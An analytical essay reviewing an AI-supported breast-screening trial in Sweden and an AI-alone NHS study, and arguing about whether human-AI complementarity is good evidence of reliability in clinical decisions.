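A Swedish trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and also helped them find cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

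| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. According to Sánchez, AI support also cut the number of readings by 44%, so the radiologists found more cancers with less work.

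The trial showed that radiologists with AI support did better than two radiologists without it. It can't show complementarity, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone. The AI alone might have done better or worse than the supported radiologists.

The 80.5% is a share of known cancers, because nobody knows how many were present. The researchers counted those found at screening plus those that came to light before the next screening. Sánchez gives the rates found at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the cancers found later gives 6.4 out of 7.95, or 80.5%, and 5.0 out of 6.76, or about 74%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding these early may save lives, or it may lead to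 treating cancers that would never have done harm. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested an AI alone, using Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers and the first radiologist 43.7%, while the AI correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women and the radiologist 95.2%. The 54.1% isn't comparable with the Swedish 80.5%, because the patients were different and the British researchers followed them for 39 months, so they counted cancers that appeared much later.

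Researchers could make an AI-only comparison without leaving women's care to software. They could take the AI's scores from the Swedish trial, choose a cut-off and calculate which women it would have recalled. Because of the selective labels problem, though, the comparison would probably undercount the AI's successes among women whom the radiologists had cleared.

### Complementarity as evidence of reliability

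The Swedish programme may be well worth adopting even if it never achieves complementarity. Ferrario and colleagues give a philosophical reason why this could be so. A patient can't check whether today's diagnosis is correct, but can be justified in accepting it if the process behind it is reliable, meaning that the process usually gives adequate answers. On this view, a history of complementarity is one piece of evidence of reliability rather than the goal. Other evidence includes validation on the right patients, sound scientific assumptions, staff training and monitoring after updates.

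Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A doctor who always follows an AI that never makes a mistake is part of a reliable process, even though no combination can beat that AI. Two poor performers can achieve complementarity and still be unreliable together.

The argument is right that complementarity shouldn't be the goal, but complementarity also deserves less weight as evidence than it gets there. Suppose the human and the AI in one clinic are each right 60% of the time and together 65%. In another, the human is right 85% of the time, the AI 92% and the two together 91%. Only the first clinic achieves complementarity, but any patient should prefer the second. The accuracy of the final decisions justifies the patient's belief. Once that accuracy is known, learning that it exceeds both individual scores adds little.

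One of Ferrario and colleagues' own examples has the same weakness. A student, Jack, solves mathematics problems with an unreliable language model, and each often corrects the other's mistakes. They argue that a classmate, Lloyd, therefore has some reason to accept Jack's answers. But if Jack and the model together are right only 55% of the time, Lloyd should solve the problems himself, even if Jack and the model would each do much worse alone.

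Complementarity is better evidence on a different question, whether a hospital should keep both the human and the AI. It may also be a sign that each catches the other's errors, which could protect patients if one gets worse. But a past score can't establish that protection, and the hospital would have to check it again after a software update.

Ferrario and colleagues also warn regulators against making complementarity a legal requirement, which is sound advice. Suppose doctors who are right 78% of the time use an AI that is right 80% of the time, and together they reach 82%. If the hospital buys an AI that is right 90% of the time and the doctors reach 89% with it, patients are better off, but the hospital no longer meets the requirement because the new AI is more accurate alone. It could comply again by going back to the weaker AI.

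One proposal is to calculate the net gain as Δ − λc, where Δ is the improvement over the better individual, c is the cost of the collaboration, and λ is the smallest improvement the institution would accept per unit of cost. If a review adds two minutes per case and a hospital requires at least half a percentage point of accuracy per minute, the review must add more than one point for the net gain to be positive. The formula applies only when the combination already beats the better individual, so it would not count the benefit of a screening programme that matched the better individual while sparing radiologists 44% of their readings.
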